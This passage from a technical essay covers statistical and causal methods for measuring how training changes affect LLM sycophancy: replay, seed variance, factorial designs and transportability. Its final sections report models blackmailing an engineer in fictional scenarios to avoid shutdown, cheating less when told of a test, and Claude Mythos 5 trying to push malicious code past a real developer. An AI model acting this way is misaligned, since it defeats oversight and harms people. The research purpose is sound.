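The assumption of stateless replies fits a chatbot that answers one message from a stranger, but many current systems remember their users. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain and Park (2025) gave models two weeks of real conversation history from 38 people. User profiles drawn from memory increased excessive agreement the most, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also found that memory can increase sycophancy. A4 therefore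 fails if the log omits the memory.

The developer can restore A4 by storing the memory text that the model received and treating it as part of the context. Replay then measures the effect of switching models while keeping the old memories. But the old model helped create those memories. A model trained on approval ratings might, over several months, record a user's mistaken beliefs as facts about the user and later defer to them. Replaying that model on memories from conversations with another model would miss this part of the effect.

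Long conversations raise a similar difficulty, because every user message after the first responds to what the old model said. Suppose a user objects to a correction five times. One model has a 10% chance of giving way after each objection, and the other has a 5% chance, if it has not already given way. Regenerating a single reply shows a gap of 5 points. Over the whole conversation, the models give way 41% and 23% of the time, a gap of 18 points.

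Williams and colleagues also regenerated only one reply, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. This is some reassurance that one reply is enough for neighbouring models and for misbehaviour that appears in a single reply. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, which can build up as a user persists. The developer could measure this build-up by simulating the user as well, but would then need to check the simulated user's reactions against real ones.

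Agents are harder still to replay, because their replies depend on files, databases and websites that change as the agents work. An unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems, so researchers have to simulate its tools' responses. Williams and colleagues used a language model to do this for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Another model, asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones, mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. When the simulator had none of this help, the rate was 11.6%.

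This result came from sessions for which the researchers had the complete state of the code. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simpler setup for customer-service agents, in which any tool that would change a record returns a made-up response in the right format. Batches of 100 simulated conversations ran in under ten minutes and revealed failed tool calls before customers encountered them. The setup does not test delays, lasting changes to records or other side effects. A developer could use it to check whether an agent corrects a customer who misremembers the refund policy, but would need a live trial to learn whether the customer received the right refund.

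## What a few ablations can establish

Replay can score a trained model on as many stored prompts as the developer likes, but it cannot add training runs. Suppose the developer trains three models with approval ratings and three without. Suppose also that runs with identical settings have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points in the share of users' mistakes they leave uncorrected. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is

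3 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.4 points.

Six runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors (about 6.8 points) either side of the estimated effect, instead of the usual 1.96. If the models trained with ratings left 6 points more mistakes uncorrected, as in the earlier traffic example, the interval would run from −0.8 to 12.8 points.

More prompts barely narrow this interval. If each model answers its own sample of 1,000 prompts and misses about 17% of the mistakes, the standard error is 2.6 points. With 100,000 prompts per model it is 2.4 points, and adding more prompts can't reduce it further. An analyst who treated all those replies as independent observations would report a margin of error of about 0.2 points, more than thirty times too small. Pooling the results with logs doesn't help either, because it reduces the noise from users but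 not from training.

| Runs in each group | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.0 points | ±12.9 points |
| 3 | 2.4 points | ±6.8 points |
| 6 | 1.7 points | ±3.9 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | ±2.8 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | ±1.9 points |

If the developer already knew the standard deviation from many earlier runs, the interval for three runs per group would be ±4.8 points, so the results of every repeated run are worth keeping.

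Using the same seeds in both groups may not help when each group has only three runs. If matched runs have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.7 points, but three pairs give an even rougher estimate of the spread, so the interval widens to ±7.5 points. With six pairs, matching narrows the interval from ±3.9 to ±3.1 points.

### How much identical runs differ

A figure of 3 points is well within the range of recent measurements, but that range is wide. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model with about 35 billion parameters to reason in Greek. Three training runs of one configuration with different seeds scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or training recipe they had measured, and they dropped five conclusions they had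 already written down.

They calculated the number of runs needed per group with the standard formula

n ≈ 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²,

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true effect. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% level. Their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have needed about 11 runs per group, and one of 3.2 points about 40. Even these numbers are rough, because with three runs the 95% interval for σ itself ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points.

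The spread across models also depended on the behaviour being measured. All three models almost always reasoned in Greek, but they omitted the requested answer line in 10%, 41% and 3% of replies. A developer therefore can't assume that the rate of uncorrected mistakes has the same spread as a benchmark score.

Safety behaviour can vary just as much. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on two harmless datasets, with five seeds for each combination. In the most extreme case, the model complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed. Fine-tuning still made the models substantially more harmful in every case, so the direction of a large effect can be clear even when its size is uncertain.

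Larger models trained by reinforcement learning have sometimes varied much less between seeds. In *MLToolBench* (2026), a 35-billion-parameter model's success rates had standard deviations of 0.6 to 1.0 points across three seeds. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), the standard deviation at 32 billion parameters was at most about half a point for coding success, but reached 3.3 points for the rate at which programs exceeded their time or memory limits. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), most standard deviations for a 4-billion-parameter model were between 1 and 3 points, and the largest was 6.9. The *MLToolBench* runs all started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, so their standard deviations leave out variation from earlier stages of training. Similarly, a developer who starts every ablation from one base model learns about the ratings' effect on that base model only.

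A single run can also give a statistically significant result that is wrong. *Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reward objectives, with three runs of each, on a measure of behavioural dependence. The three runs of one objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant within its own run, but their signs differed, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the two objectives.

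Few such measurements exist for behaviours like sycophancy. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) compared cognitive biases across three seeds and notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covered 104 combinations of model and dataset but trained each only once, so its uncertainty estimates leave out much of the variation between runs.

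A developer can identify which measures are likely to be noisy across repeated runs from how much their scores fluctuate near the end of a single run. For *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters, varying the starting weights in ten and the order of the data in the other ten. Benchmarks that varied more across these runs also varied more across the last few checkpoints of one run (R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order). However, a strong correlation does not mean that the two spreads are equal, and the evidence comes from pretraining.

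Borrowing a standard deviation from another project is risky too. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, found that detecting one difference required five seeds with 460 hours of training data but only one with 960 hours. None of these figures include variation between versions of a treatment, such as two teams' safety datasets, which would add to the spread.

### Why separate effects do not give the joint effect

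Developers usually make several changes at once. Let A and B be two training changes, each equal to 1 if a run includes it and 0 if not. Two models of the world agree about every run that includes at most one of the changes:

Y = 10 + A + B

Y = 10 + A + B + 13AB.

| Mistakes left uncorrected | Neither change | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 10% | 11% | 11% | 12% |
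| Second model | 10% | 11% | 11% | 25% |

Each change alone adds 1 point in both models, but together they add 2 points in the first and 15 in the second. Ablations of A alone and B alone would give the same results in both models, so no formula based on those ablations can give the joint effect. The two teams' ablations described earlier could be combined only because the ratings acted solely through the reward model's preference, which also varied in the data team's runs.

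"No interaction" also means different things on different scales. Suppose the baseline rate is 10% and each change alone raises it to 20%. If the changes add in percentage points, the joint rate is 30%. If each multiplies the odds by the same factor whether or not the other is present, the joint rate is 36%. Separate ablations can't distinguish these cases either.

A *full factorial* experiment removes the ambiguity by training at least one run with every combination of changes. Five yes-or-no changes require 32 runs, and ten require 1,024. This design uses the runs efficiently because each one contributes to the estimate for every change. With 32 runs and a standard deviation of 3 points, each change is present in 16 runs and absent from 16, so the standard error of its average effect is 1.1 points. Spreading the same 32 runs over a baseline and five single-change configurations would give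 a standard error of about 1.8 points and no information about interactions.

Interactions are harder to estimate than average effects. For two changes with three runs of each combination, or 12 runs in all, the interaction has a standard error of 3.5 points and a 95% interval of ±8.0. An experiment of this size would detect the 13-point interaction above but could easily miss one of 5 points.

If the developer assumes that no three changes interact, half of the factorial is enough. The 16 combinations that contain an even number of the five changes determine every average effect and every pairwise interaction. But 16 runs then have to supply 16 estimates, which leaves no data for estimating the variation between runs. A developer who only needs to decide whether to release all five changes together can instead compare several runs with all of them against several with none, though this won't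 show which change caused a problem.

### Causal aggregation

Another way to avoid a full factorial is to assume that the effects have a simple form. Roquero Gimenez and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Causal Aggregation*, developed a method for combining experiments that each randomise only a few variables. Their motivation was website testing, where a company runs many small experiments but cannot vary everything at once. Unlike do-calculus, the method doesn't need a known causal graph. In its basic version it instead assumes that the outcome is a linear function of its causes:

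Y = β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + hidden causes and noise.

If an experiment randomises X₁, then X₁ is independent of the hidden causes and noise. With variables measured from their averages, the correct coefficients must therefore satisfy

E[X₁(Y − β₁X₁ − β₂X₂ − …)] = 0

in that experiment. An experiment on X₂ gives a second equation, and so on. One distinct equation per variable is enough to determine all the coefficients.

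In training terms, their first example could have X₁ as the weight on approval ratings and X₂ as the share of advice conversations in the training data, both in standard units. A one-unit increase in either directly raises Y by 1. Teams that increase the weight by one unit also tend to increase the advice share by one unit, and a hidden cause affects all three variables. An experiment on the weight gives an effect of 2, because it includes the effect of the extra advice conversations. An experiment on the advice share gives an effect of 1. Adding the two results gives 3, which counts the advice conversations twice. The correct equations are β₁ + β₂ = 2 and β₂ = 1, so each coefficient is 1, and setting both variables one unit higher raises Y by 2. An ordinary regression on the observational data would give 1.16 for each coefficient.

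The equations can also come from an instrumental variable or from adjustment for a variable's known causes. When there are more equations than coefficients, the extra ones make the estimates more precise if their assumptions hold.

Roquero Gimenez and Rothenhäusler also extended the method to curved relationships and interactions. The extended method can recover an interaction only if some experiment randomises the interacting variables together. With separate ablations of A and B, it treats the interaction as zero and estimates a joint effect of 2 points in both of the worlds above. For five changes with only pairwise interactions, the developer needs ten experiments, one for each pair, or fewer if some experiments randomise more than two changes.

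Two further conditions may be hard to meet. The relationship between the causes and the outcome must be the same in every experiment, which is doubtful if different teams ran their ablations on different base models. The nonlinear version also requires every experiment to cover the same range of values for all the variables, but a typical ablation holds all but one ingredient fixed.

### Evidence that training changes interact

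The GPT-4o update of April 2025 followed the procedure most exposed to this problem. OpenAI explained that it often tests many small training changes independently, then merges them into a single model for evaluation. Each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own, but the merged model was sycophantic.

That is consistent with an interaction but does not establish one. OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so a change could look beneficial while making the model slightly more sycophantic. If ratings, memory and fresher data each added 2 points, the total would be 6 points with no interaction, and ablations with three runs per group would probably not detect a 2-point effect. Distinguishing the two explanations would require runs with some of the eight combinations of the three changes, all scored for sycophancy. The earlier example of normalised rewards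 gives some reason to expect an interaction between rewards, because adding an approval reward cut the incentive to correct mistakes by 29%.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports a much clearer case. The researchers fine-tuned small open models on two kinds of data: contaminated examples, which came from a source associated with some trait, and clean examples of the same task. In one experiment the trait was answering in German, although no training example contained a German word. Models trained on both kinds of data answered in German in up to 72% of replies, but only to prompts that shared a marker with the contaminated examples. Models trained on only one kind never answered in German, and training longer on the contaminated data alone did not change this.

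The interaction also appeared with harmful behaviour, though it was smaller. With contaminated data alone, 6.7% of replies were misaligned under the prompt used for that data in training, close to the original model's rate. With clean data added, the rate was 15.7%. The rate under an ordinary prompt did not change, so a developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have missed the increase.

These results are nonlinear even in a single variable. When Clarke and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed and varied the contaminated share, the rate of German replies was zero at both extremes and reached 58.7% in between. A straight line through the two extremes would predict zero everywhere.

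Their proposed explanation resembles the confounding in a release history. In the contaminated data, the task and the marker always occur together, so it is impossible to tell from the data alone which of them goes with the trait. Training then tends to attach the trait to the task, so the trait does not appear on other kinds of prompt. Adding clean examples of the same task without the trait removes the ambiguity, and the trait becomes attached to the marker.

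Clarke and colleagues worked with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, apart from a small image classifier, and designed the data to reveal the effect. Their results show that additivity can fail completely and that testing each dataset separately would have missed the problem, but they don't show how often ordinary training changes interact. Additivity is most plausible for small changes that affect different behaviours, so it would be a poor assumption for approval ratings combined with another reward for pleasing users.

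### Choosing which ablations to run

A developer who can run only a few ablations can use the causal graph to help choose them. Akbari, Etesami and Kiyavash (2022), in *Experimental Design for Causal Effect Identification*, studied how to identify a chosen effect at the lowest cost, given the graph and a cost for setting each variable. The cost of an intervention is the sum of the costs of its variables, observation is free, and a variable that nobody can set has an infinite cost.

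The solution uses hedges, the patterns of hidden common causes that prevent identification. Setting a variable removes every hedge that contains it. When the variables whose response is needed form a single confounded component, the effect becomes identified exactly when the intervention includes at least one settable variable from each hedge. Finding the cheapest such intervention is a *minimum hitting set* problem. Suppose one hedge contains the filter and the share of rated conversations, and another contains the filter and the reward model's preference. If the filter costs 3 to randomise and the other two variables cost 2 each, randomising the cheapest variable in each hedge costs 4, while randomising the filter alone removes both hedges and costs 3.

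A graph may have exponentially many hedges, so the exact algorithm avoids listing them all.

1. Include every variable that directly affects the component and also shares a hidden cause with it. These are unavoidable.
2. Find one remaining hedge, and keep removing its cheapest variable until removing another would leave no hedge.
3. Find the cheapest set that hits all the hedges found so far.
4. If this set identifies the effect, stop. Otherwise, find a hedge that it misses and repeat.

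In simulations this usually took only a few rounds, but the worst case takes exponential time. Akbari and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Even approximating the minimum cost to better than a logarithmic factor is intractable under standard assumptions. They also give two faster methods whose running time grows with the cube of the number of variables. Both always return an intervention that identifies the effect, but not necessarily one with the minimum cost.

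Adding a single arrow to the graph can change which variable the developer has to randomise. In the earlier graph, where the filter W affects the share X, which affects the outcome Y, the only hedge contains all three variables. Randomising either W or X is enough, so the developer can choose whichever takes fewer resources. If the filter also affects the outcome directly, W becomes part of the component whose response is needed, and randomising it no longer helps. The developer then has to randomise X, even if that takes more resources.

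The method assumes that each intervention supplies unlimited data, so it is a poor guide to the number of runs. Most of a developer's cost comes from the runs, and randomising a second ingredient in the same runs may cost almost nothing. A variable that is cheap to randomise may also have only a weak effect on the variable of interest. In the earlier instrumental-variable calculation, the filter changed the chance of a high share by only 40 percentage points. Dividing the filter's effect by 0.4 would turn a standard error of 2.4 points into about 6. The algorithm is best for ruling out experiments that could never answer the question. The developer can then compare the precision of the remaining experiments.

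### Bounds on an effect that is not identified

If no affordable experiment identifies the effect, the data may still limit it. Return to the imaginary company with unlimited releases, and let x stand for using approval ratings and y for leaving a mistake uncorrected. The probability of y if every release used ratings has two parts. The first comes from releases that used ratings anyway, and by consistency it equals P(x, y), which the company can observe. The second comes from releases that did not use them. Nobody knows how those would have turned out with ratings, but their contribution must lie between zero and their total share, 1 − P(x). Therefore

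P(x, y) ≤ P(y | do(x)) ≤ P(x, y) + 1 − P(x).

If half of the releases used ratings and those releases left 20% of mistakes uncorrected, then P(x, y) = 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and P(y | do(x)) lies between 0.1 and 0.6 whatever the hidden causes are.

Such bounds can never show whether the ratings help or harm. Suppose the releases without ratings left 10% of mistakes uncorrected. By the same argument, the rate without ratings lies between 5% and 55%, so the effect lies between −45 and +55 percentage points. The range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, because each rate is unobserved for half the population and the two halves make up the whole.

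An ablation can narrow the range even if the developer doesn't fully control the treatment. Suppose the company asks a random selection of teams to use ratings and the rest not to, and 95% of teams in each group comply. In the first group, the releases with ratings leave 20% of mistakes uncorrected. In the second, the releases without ratings leave 10% uncorrected.

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
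|---|---|---|
| Rate with ratings, from the first group | 0.95 × 20% = 19% | 19% + 5% = 24% |
| Rate without ratings, from the second group | 0.95 × 10% = 9.5% | 9.5% + 5% = 14.5% |
| Effect of the ratings | 19% − 14.5% = 4.5 points | 24% − 9.5% = 14.5 points |

The ratings must therefore do harm, even if the teams that refused differ from the others in unknown ways. With 90% compliance, the range would be −1 to +19 points, so the sign would again be uncertain. The calculation assumes that the request affects the outcome only through the use of ratings. With few runs, each bound also has a margin of error, which may be wider than the gap between the bounds.

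### Sensitivity analysis

The bounds allow for hidden differences of any size, most of them implausible. Sensitivity analysis instead finds how large a hidden difference would have to be to change the conclusion. In the release history above, mistakes go uncorrected 20% of the time with ratings and 10% without. Suppose both groups of teams had trained their models in the same way. Let δ be how many percentage points higher the rate of uncorrected mistakes would then be for the teams without ratings than for the other teams. For simplicity, we assume that δ is the same whether that shared training uses ratings or not.

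If everyone used ratings, the two kinds of team would have rates of 20 and 20 + δ, for an average of 20 + δ/2. If nobody did, their rates would be 10 − δ and 10, for an average of 10 − δ/2. The effect of ratings is the difference between these averages, 10 + δ points. If careful teams use ratings more often, δ is positive and the true harm is greater than the observed 10 points. The harm would be zero only if δ were −10, meaning that the teams that chose ratings would have left 10 points more mistakes uncorrected than the other teams even without ratings.

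The developer can compare this figure with differences it has measured. If recorded traits such as budget and product account for a difference of only 3 points between the two kinds of team, an unrecorded trait would have to matter more than three times as much to cancel the effect. This comparison doesn't rule out such a trait, but it helps colleagues judge how plausible one is and gives them a specific number to dispute.

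### Errors in a fused estimate

An identified formula can combine a few noisy runs with a huge but possibly biased log, and the two sources contribute different kinds of error. In the earlier chain, the 40-point difference in first-reply acceptance came from the ablations and the 25-point difference in uncorrected endings came from the log, so the estimated effect was 0.4 × 25 = 10 points. Its variance is approximately

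(0.25)² × Var(acceptance difference) + (0.4)² × Var(log difference).

With three runs per group and a standard deviation of 3 points in acceptance, the first difference has a standard error of 2.4 points, which contributes 0.25 × 2.4 ≈ 0.6 points to the error of the result. If the log has 100,000 independent conversations, 40% of which begin with an acceptance, the second difference has a standard error of about 0.25 points and contributes 0.1 points. The 95% interval is about ±1.7 points, and almost all of its width comes from the ablations.

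If users' certainty biases the log difference upward from 25 points to 35, the estimate rises from 10 points to 14. That 4-point error is larger than the whole margin, and more conversations would not reduce it.

A real analysis would describe each reply in much more detail than "accepts" or "corrects", and would use a machine-learning model to predict how the conversation ends. Frauen and colleagues warn that errors in such intermediate predictions can carry over into the estimated effect and make its confidence interval invalid. They recommend *debiased machine learning*, a family of methods that corrects for these errors. For the chain, a debiased estimate of the rate under do(x) is

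average of m(z) over the ablation replies + average of w(z) × (y − m(z)) over the log,

where m(z) is the predicted outcome after reply z, and w(z) is how common that reply is under x divided by how common it is in the log.

Suppose the prediction model gives 20% after an acceptance, when the true rate in the log is 30%, but accurately gives 5% after a correction. For models trained with ratings, which accept 60% of mistakes, the uncorrected estimate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%. Acceptances make up 40% of the log, so their weight is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Correcting the estimate adds 0.4 × 1.5 × 10 = 6 points, giving the right answer, 20%. If the weight were a tenth too low, the result would be 19.4%, an error of 0.6 points instead of 6. As with the doubly robust estimate for routers, a large error remains only if the predictions and the weights are both badly wrong. In 2023, Yonghan Jung and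 colleagues extended this kind of protection to every effect that is generally identifiable from a collection of observational and experimental sources.

Debiasing corrects the prediction model, not the causal graph, and it doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. The developer can keep that variation in the confidence interval by calculating the fused estimate separately for each run. Three runs with ratings and three without give six estimates, and the developer can compare the two groups using the same margin of 2.78 standard errors as in a direct ablation. All six estimates share any error in the log-based predictions, so that error needs a separate allowance.

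## Carrying ablation results over to the deployed model

Ablations measure the effect of the ratings on the models the developer trained and the prompts it tested. Suppose the ratings raise the share of mistakes left uncorrected by 12 percentage points on advice prompts and by 2 points on coding prompts. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the average effect is 7 points. If real prompts are 20% advice and 80% coding, and nothing else differs, the effect in deployment is 0.2 × 12 + 0.8 × 2 = 4 points.

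The deployed model usually differs from the ablation models in other ways too. It is often larger, and it may behave differently when it recognises a test. An effect is *transportable* if we can determine it in a new setting from experiments in the original setting, observations in the new one, and explicit assumptions about how the two differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) developed this definition in *External Validity* because methodologists had long listed reasons why results fail to generalise but had rarely stated the assumptions under which they do.

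### Selection diagrams and reweighting

Pearl and Bareinboim state the assumptions in a *selection diagram*, which is the causal graph that the two settings share, with extra nodes marking where they may differ. An arrow from one of these nodes to a variable means that the variable's mechanism, or the distribution of the unmeasured factors behind it, may differ between the settings. Leaving the node out is a stronger assumption than including it because it rules out such a difference, just as leaving out an arrow between two variables rules out a direct effect.

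In the running example, the training change X and the prompt Q affect the reply M, and the prompt and reply together determine whether a mistake stands uncorrected, Y. When only the mix of prompts differs, the diagram has one selection node, pointing to Q. Let z be the type of prompt, and let an asterisk mark the deployed setting. Then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*)

= Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z).

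The first line follows from the ordinary rules of probability, with s* standing for "in the deployed setting". Rule 1 of do-calculus removes s* from the first factor because the outcome doesn't depend on the setting once we know the type of prompt. Rule 3 removes do(x) from the second factor because the training change doesn't alter what users ask. We can then estimate the first factor of the result from the ablations and the second from the deployment log.

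The formula requires z to block every path from a selection node to Y once X is set, a condition that Pearl and Bareinboim call *S-admissibility*. The training change must also not affect z, and the ablations must have tested every type of prompt that occurs in deployment. A selection node that points only to X does not violate S-admissibility. For example, teams may choose ratings more often for some products than for others, but the random assignment in the ablations removes that influence.

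*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the safety data used to train Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools. Such data had been enough for models that people used for chat. But when the Claude 4 models acted as agents in fictional scenarios, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. A developer who had measured the effect of the safety data only on chats would have had no estimate of its effect on agents, and reweighting the chat results could not have provided one.

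Reweighting also goes wrong when the recorded variable is only a proxy for the one that matters. Suppose the developer recorded the length of each prompt but not the task, and the effect is still 12 points on advice and 2 on coding, regardless of length. In the test set, 80% of advice prompts and 20% of coding prompts are long, so the measured effect is 10 points on long prompts and 4 on short ones. In real traffic, 68% of prompts are long, compared with 50% in the test set, so reweighting by length gives an estimate of 0.68 × 10 + 0.32 × 4 ≈ 8.1 points.

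| Why real prompts are longer | Share asking for advice | True effect | Effect after reweighting by length |
|---|---|---|---|
| People write longer prompts for both tasks | 50% | 7 points | 8.1 points |
| More people ask for advice | 80% | 10 points | 8.1 points |

The estimate is wrong in both cases, in opposite directions, and the developer can't tell from recorded lengths which case holds. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point with language skills as a proxy for age. Two populations may differ in skills because they differ in age or because people in one of them learn the language earlier, and each explanation requires a different formula. The developer has to decide where to place the selection nodes using knowledge of how the settings differ. In this example, the developer could also go back and label the tasks.

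Scale, test recognition and scoring put selection nodes elsewhere in the diagram.

| What differs | Mechanism it alters | Can reweighting by prompt help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of prompts | Which prompts arrive (Q) | Yes |
| Model size or stage of training | How replies depend on prompts and training (M) | No |
| Whether the model takes the situation for a test | The same mechanism, through cues in the situation | Only if some test prompts pass as real |
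| How the developer scores a reply | What counts as the outcome (Y) | No |

If every variable had a selection node, the ablations would give no information about deployment, and the developer would have to identify the effect from deployment data alone. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (2013) gives a procedure that decides, for any selection diagram, whether an effect is transportable, and includes examples where it is not.

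### Smaller and partly trained models

Developers run most ablations on models much smaller than the one they release. Size changes how replies depend on training, so the selection node points to M, and conditioning on a description of the prompt, however detailed, doesn't block the path from that node to the outcome. A 6-point effect in a small model is therefore compatible with any effect in a large one. Developers can only link the two effects using experience with other training changes.

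The best evidence of this kind concerns the choice of pretraining data. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. The corpora differed in their sources, filtering and removal of duplicates. For each pair of corpora, the study treated the one with the higher average score at 1 billion parameters as better, then checked whether results from smaller models gave the same ranking.

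Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of pairs. Training data grew in proportion to model size, so each of these models took only about 2% of the compute of a full-size one. This is useful for a developer with hundreds of options to screen, but 25 corpora make 300 pairs, so about 60 comparisons were wrong.

Some of those 60 are errors caused by noise, not cases where the effect of the data reversed with size. Suppose one corpus is better by 1 point at every size, and single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. Comparing one run on each corpus would then pick the worse one 24% of the time. Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs at the largest size, and attribute better predictions partly to low variation between runs and large differences between corpora.

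Prediction accuracy also depended heavily on the benchmark. Small models predicted the ranking on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, predictions beat a trivial guess only when they came from partly trained models of the full size. Several other benchmarks gave no useful signal until the models' compute passed some threshold.

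A threshold like this could hide the harm caused by approval ratings. A model too small to know that a medicine is dangerous with alcohol can't correct a user's mistake about it, whatever its reward. It might leave 95% of such mistakes uncorrected with or without the ratings, so the ablation would show no effect. The full-size model left 17% uncorrected with the ratings and 11% without them.

Finer measurements can detect some of what such a score misses. When Magnusson and colleagues scored small models on the probability they gave to the right answer, instead of on whether they chose it, several benchmarks, including the coding tests MBPP and HumanEval, became more than 80% predictable with 0.01% of the compute. A developer could similarly record the probability a small model gives to a prepared correction and to a prepared reply that accepts the mistake. This would show whether the ratings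 shift the balance between the two before the shift is large enough to change the model's replies.

#### Ablating at several sizes

Another common response is to run the ablations at several sizes and extrapolate. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this. The basic one fits a curve for the model's prediction error, or *loss*, as a function of computing C,

L(C) = A / C^α + E,

and a second, S-shaped curve that turns loss into accuracy. None of the eight picked the better corpus more often than a simple ranking at one size with the same total computing.

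A ranking is enough for choosing between corpora, but a developer who wants to know how large an effect will be, or whether it will change sign, has to extrapolate. Suppose the ratings raise uncorrected mistakes by 6 points at 1 billion parameters, 4 points at 3 billion and 2 points at 10 billion. A straight line through these results, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives a reduction of 2 points at 100 billion, so the ratings would help the deployed model. But with three runs per group at each size and the standard deviation of 3 points used earlier, the prediction has a standard error of more than 5 points even if the straight line is correct, so the data would also be consistent with substantial harm.

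Such a reversal is plausible for approval ratings. Users of a weak model might mostly reward replies that make sense, which would favour accuracy. Once nearly all replies make sense, agreement might influence the ratings more. This is speculation, and *DataDecide* cannot test it, because its benchmarks are multiple-choice and coding tests and its largest model is small by current standards. Kutasov and colleagues study behaviour closer to the kind at issue, but write that they have no systematic evidence on how their alignment methods scale. They did see improvements in every production model they applied the methods to, starting with Opus 4.5.

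#### Earlier and later stages of training

*DataDecide* found that, for the same amount of compute, an unfinished run of a larger model ranked pretraining corpora as accurately as a finished run of a smaller one. A developer with enough compute for only part of a full-size run therefore doesn't have to use a small model, at least for choosing pretraining data.

The effect of a change made late in training can depend on the training that came before it. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues added a stage between pretraining and alignment training, in which they trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models should follow. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which principles those documents described. The effect of adding approval ratings may likewise depend on the base model. If the developer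 plans to change the base model before release, it should run the ablations on the new one, or on several base models to see how much the effect varies.

Later training could also erase an effect. Kutasov and colleagues tested this with four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had first trained on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. All four then received the same reinforcement learning on harmlessness, and the three kept their advantage over the fourth. That is encouraging for this kind of change, but the reinforcement learning was also meant to make the models safer. Later training on approval ratings would reward different behaviour, so the developer would have to test it separately.

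### When the model recognises a test

Even a full-size ablation model may behave differently in testing than in deployment. If it does, the setting affects the reply directly, and the selection node again points to M.

Recent models often consider whether they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published figures on this in December 2026, alongside *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

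A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without acting on it. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure closer to behaviour. Anthropic's investigators examined transcripts of automated audits with interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, they connected awareness of a test to a specific choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic reported neither the direction nor the size of the change in behaviour. A developer needs both to correct a test result for that change.

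Two studies from November 2026 measured changes in behaviour. In one of them, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks at OpenAI. All six did worse in evaluations than in comparable situations in real use, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only under observation. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed success rates substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was wrong.

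In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice used a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |
| Difference between the versions | 23 points | 46 points |

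peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers one task. It also doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, who studied other models and other behaviour. But it suggests that sensitivity to tests can vary a lot between neighbouring versions, which is the worst case for a developer who wants to compare them.

If recognising a test lowered the rate of uncorrected mistakes by 5 points in every model, both measured rates would be too low, but the difference between models trained with and without ratings would be unaffected. If only the models trained with ratings behaved better in tests, true rates of 17% and 11% might appear as 12% and 11%, and the measured harm would be 1 point instead of 6. In the Fable comparison, the added line doubled the difference between the versions, so it isn't safe to assume that the errors cancel.

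During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code past a real developer who had nothing to do with the test. Newer models behaved better when the investigators examined them, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The test results alone fit both explanations, which lead to different predictions about real use.

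#### Discarding the suspicious episodes

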